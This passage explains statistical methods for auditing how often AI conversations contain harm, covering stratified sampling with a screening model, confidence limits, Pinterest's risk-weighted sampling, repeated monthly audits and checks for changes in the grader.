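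Suppose harm occurs in 1 conversation in 10,000, and a screening model can flag 1% of traffic that contains 80% of the harm. A simple random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain one harmful conversation on average. If the auditor instead samples 5,000 from the flagged traffic and 5,000 from the rest, the flagged sample alone would contain about 40. The standard error of the estimated rate falls from 100% of the true rate to 64%.

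Stratifying makes the upper limit worse, because the low-risk group makes up 99% of traffic and 5,000 conversations from it with no harms only limit its rate to 0.06% at 95% confidence. Splitting the 5% error between the groups gives a total limit of about 0.08%, compared with 0.03% for a simple random sample with no harms and 0.05% for one with a single harm. Stratification gives the auditor more harms to study, but it lowers the limit only if the auditor has independent grounds for trusting the screening model about the low-risk group. In a test on 5,000 conversations, the screen that Sharma and colleagues used removed 11.7% of those with moderate or severe potential for distortion.

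Pinterest's system varies the sampling rate continuously according to views and a risk score. Dobi and colleagues report 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample as when they sampled by views alone. In their simulation, using the risk score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the score itself, because the few violations with low scores then had very large weights.

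These weights also apply to grading errors. In the example with 5,000 conversations from each group, one false flag in the low-risk group adds 0.02 percentage points to the estimate, which is twice the true rate. People should therefore check every flag from that group.

### Repeated audits

Repeated audits can detect a change in the harm rate, but only after it has happened. Suppose twelve monthly audits of 1,000 conversations each find no harms. Together they limit the year's average rate to 0.025% at 95% confidence, even if the rate varied from month to month. For any one month chosen in advance, the limit is 0.30%. For all twelve monthly limits to hold at once with 95% confidence, each must be raised to 0.55%.

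Detecting a change takes more data than most audits collect. An auditor would need about 22,000 correctly graded random outputs a day to have an 80% chance of noticing that a harm had doubled from 1 in 10,000, by the planning rule Dobi and colleagues use to compare one week with another. They add that, for many of their policies, grading quality and changes in topic cause more of the daily swings than sampling error, the only one of the three that a larger sample reduces.

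The grader can also change when its provider updates it. When an alert goes off, Pinterest's team regrades the same items and has specialists check those with the most influence on the estimate. An auditor can extend this check by keeping old samples. If the estimated rate halves under a new grader, regrading last year's outputs with it will show how much of the fall comes from the grader.
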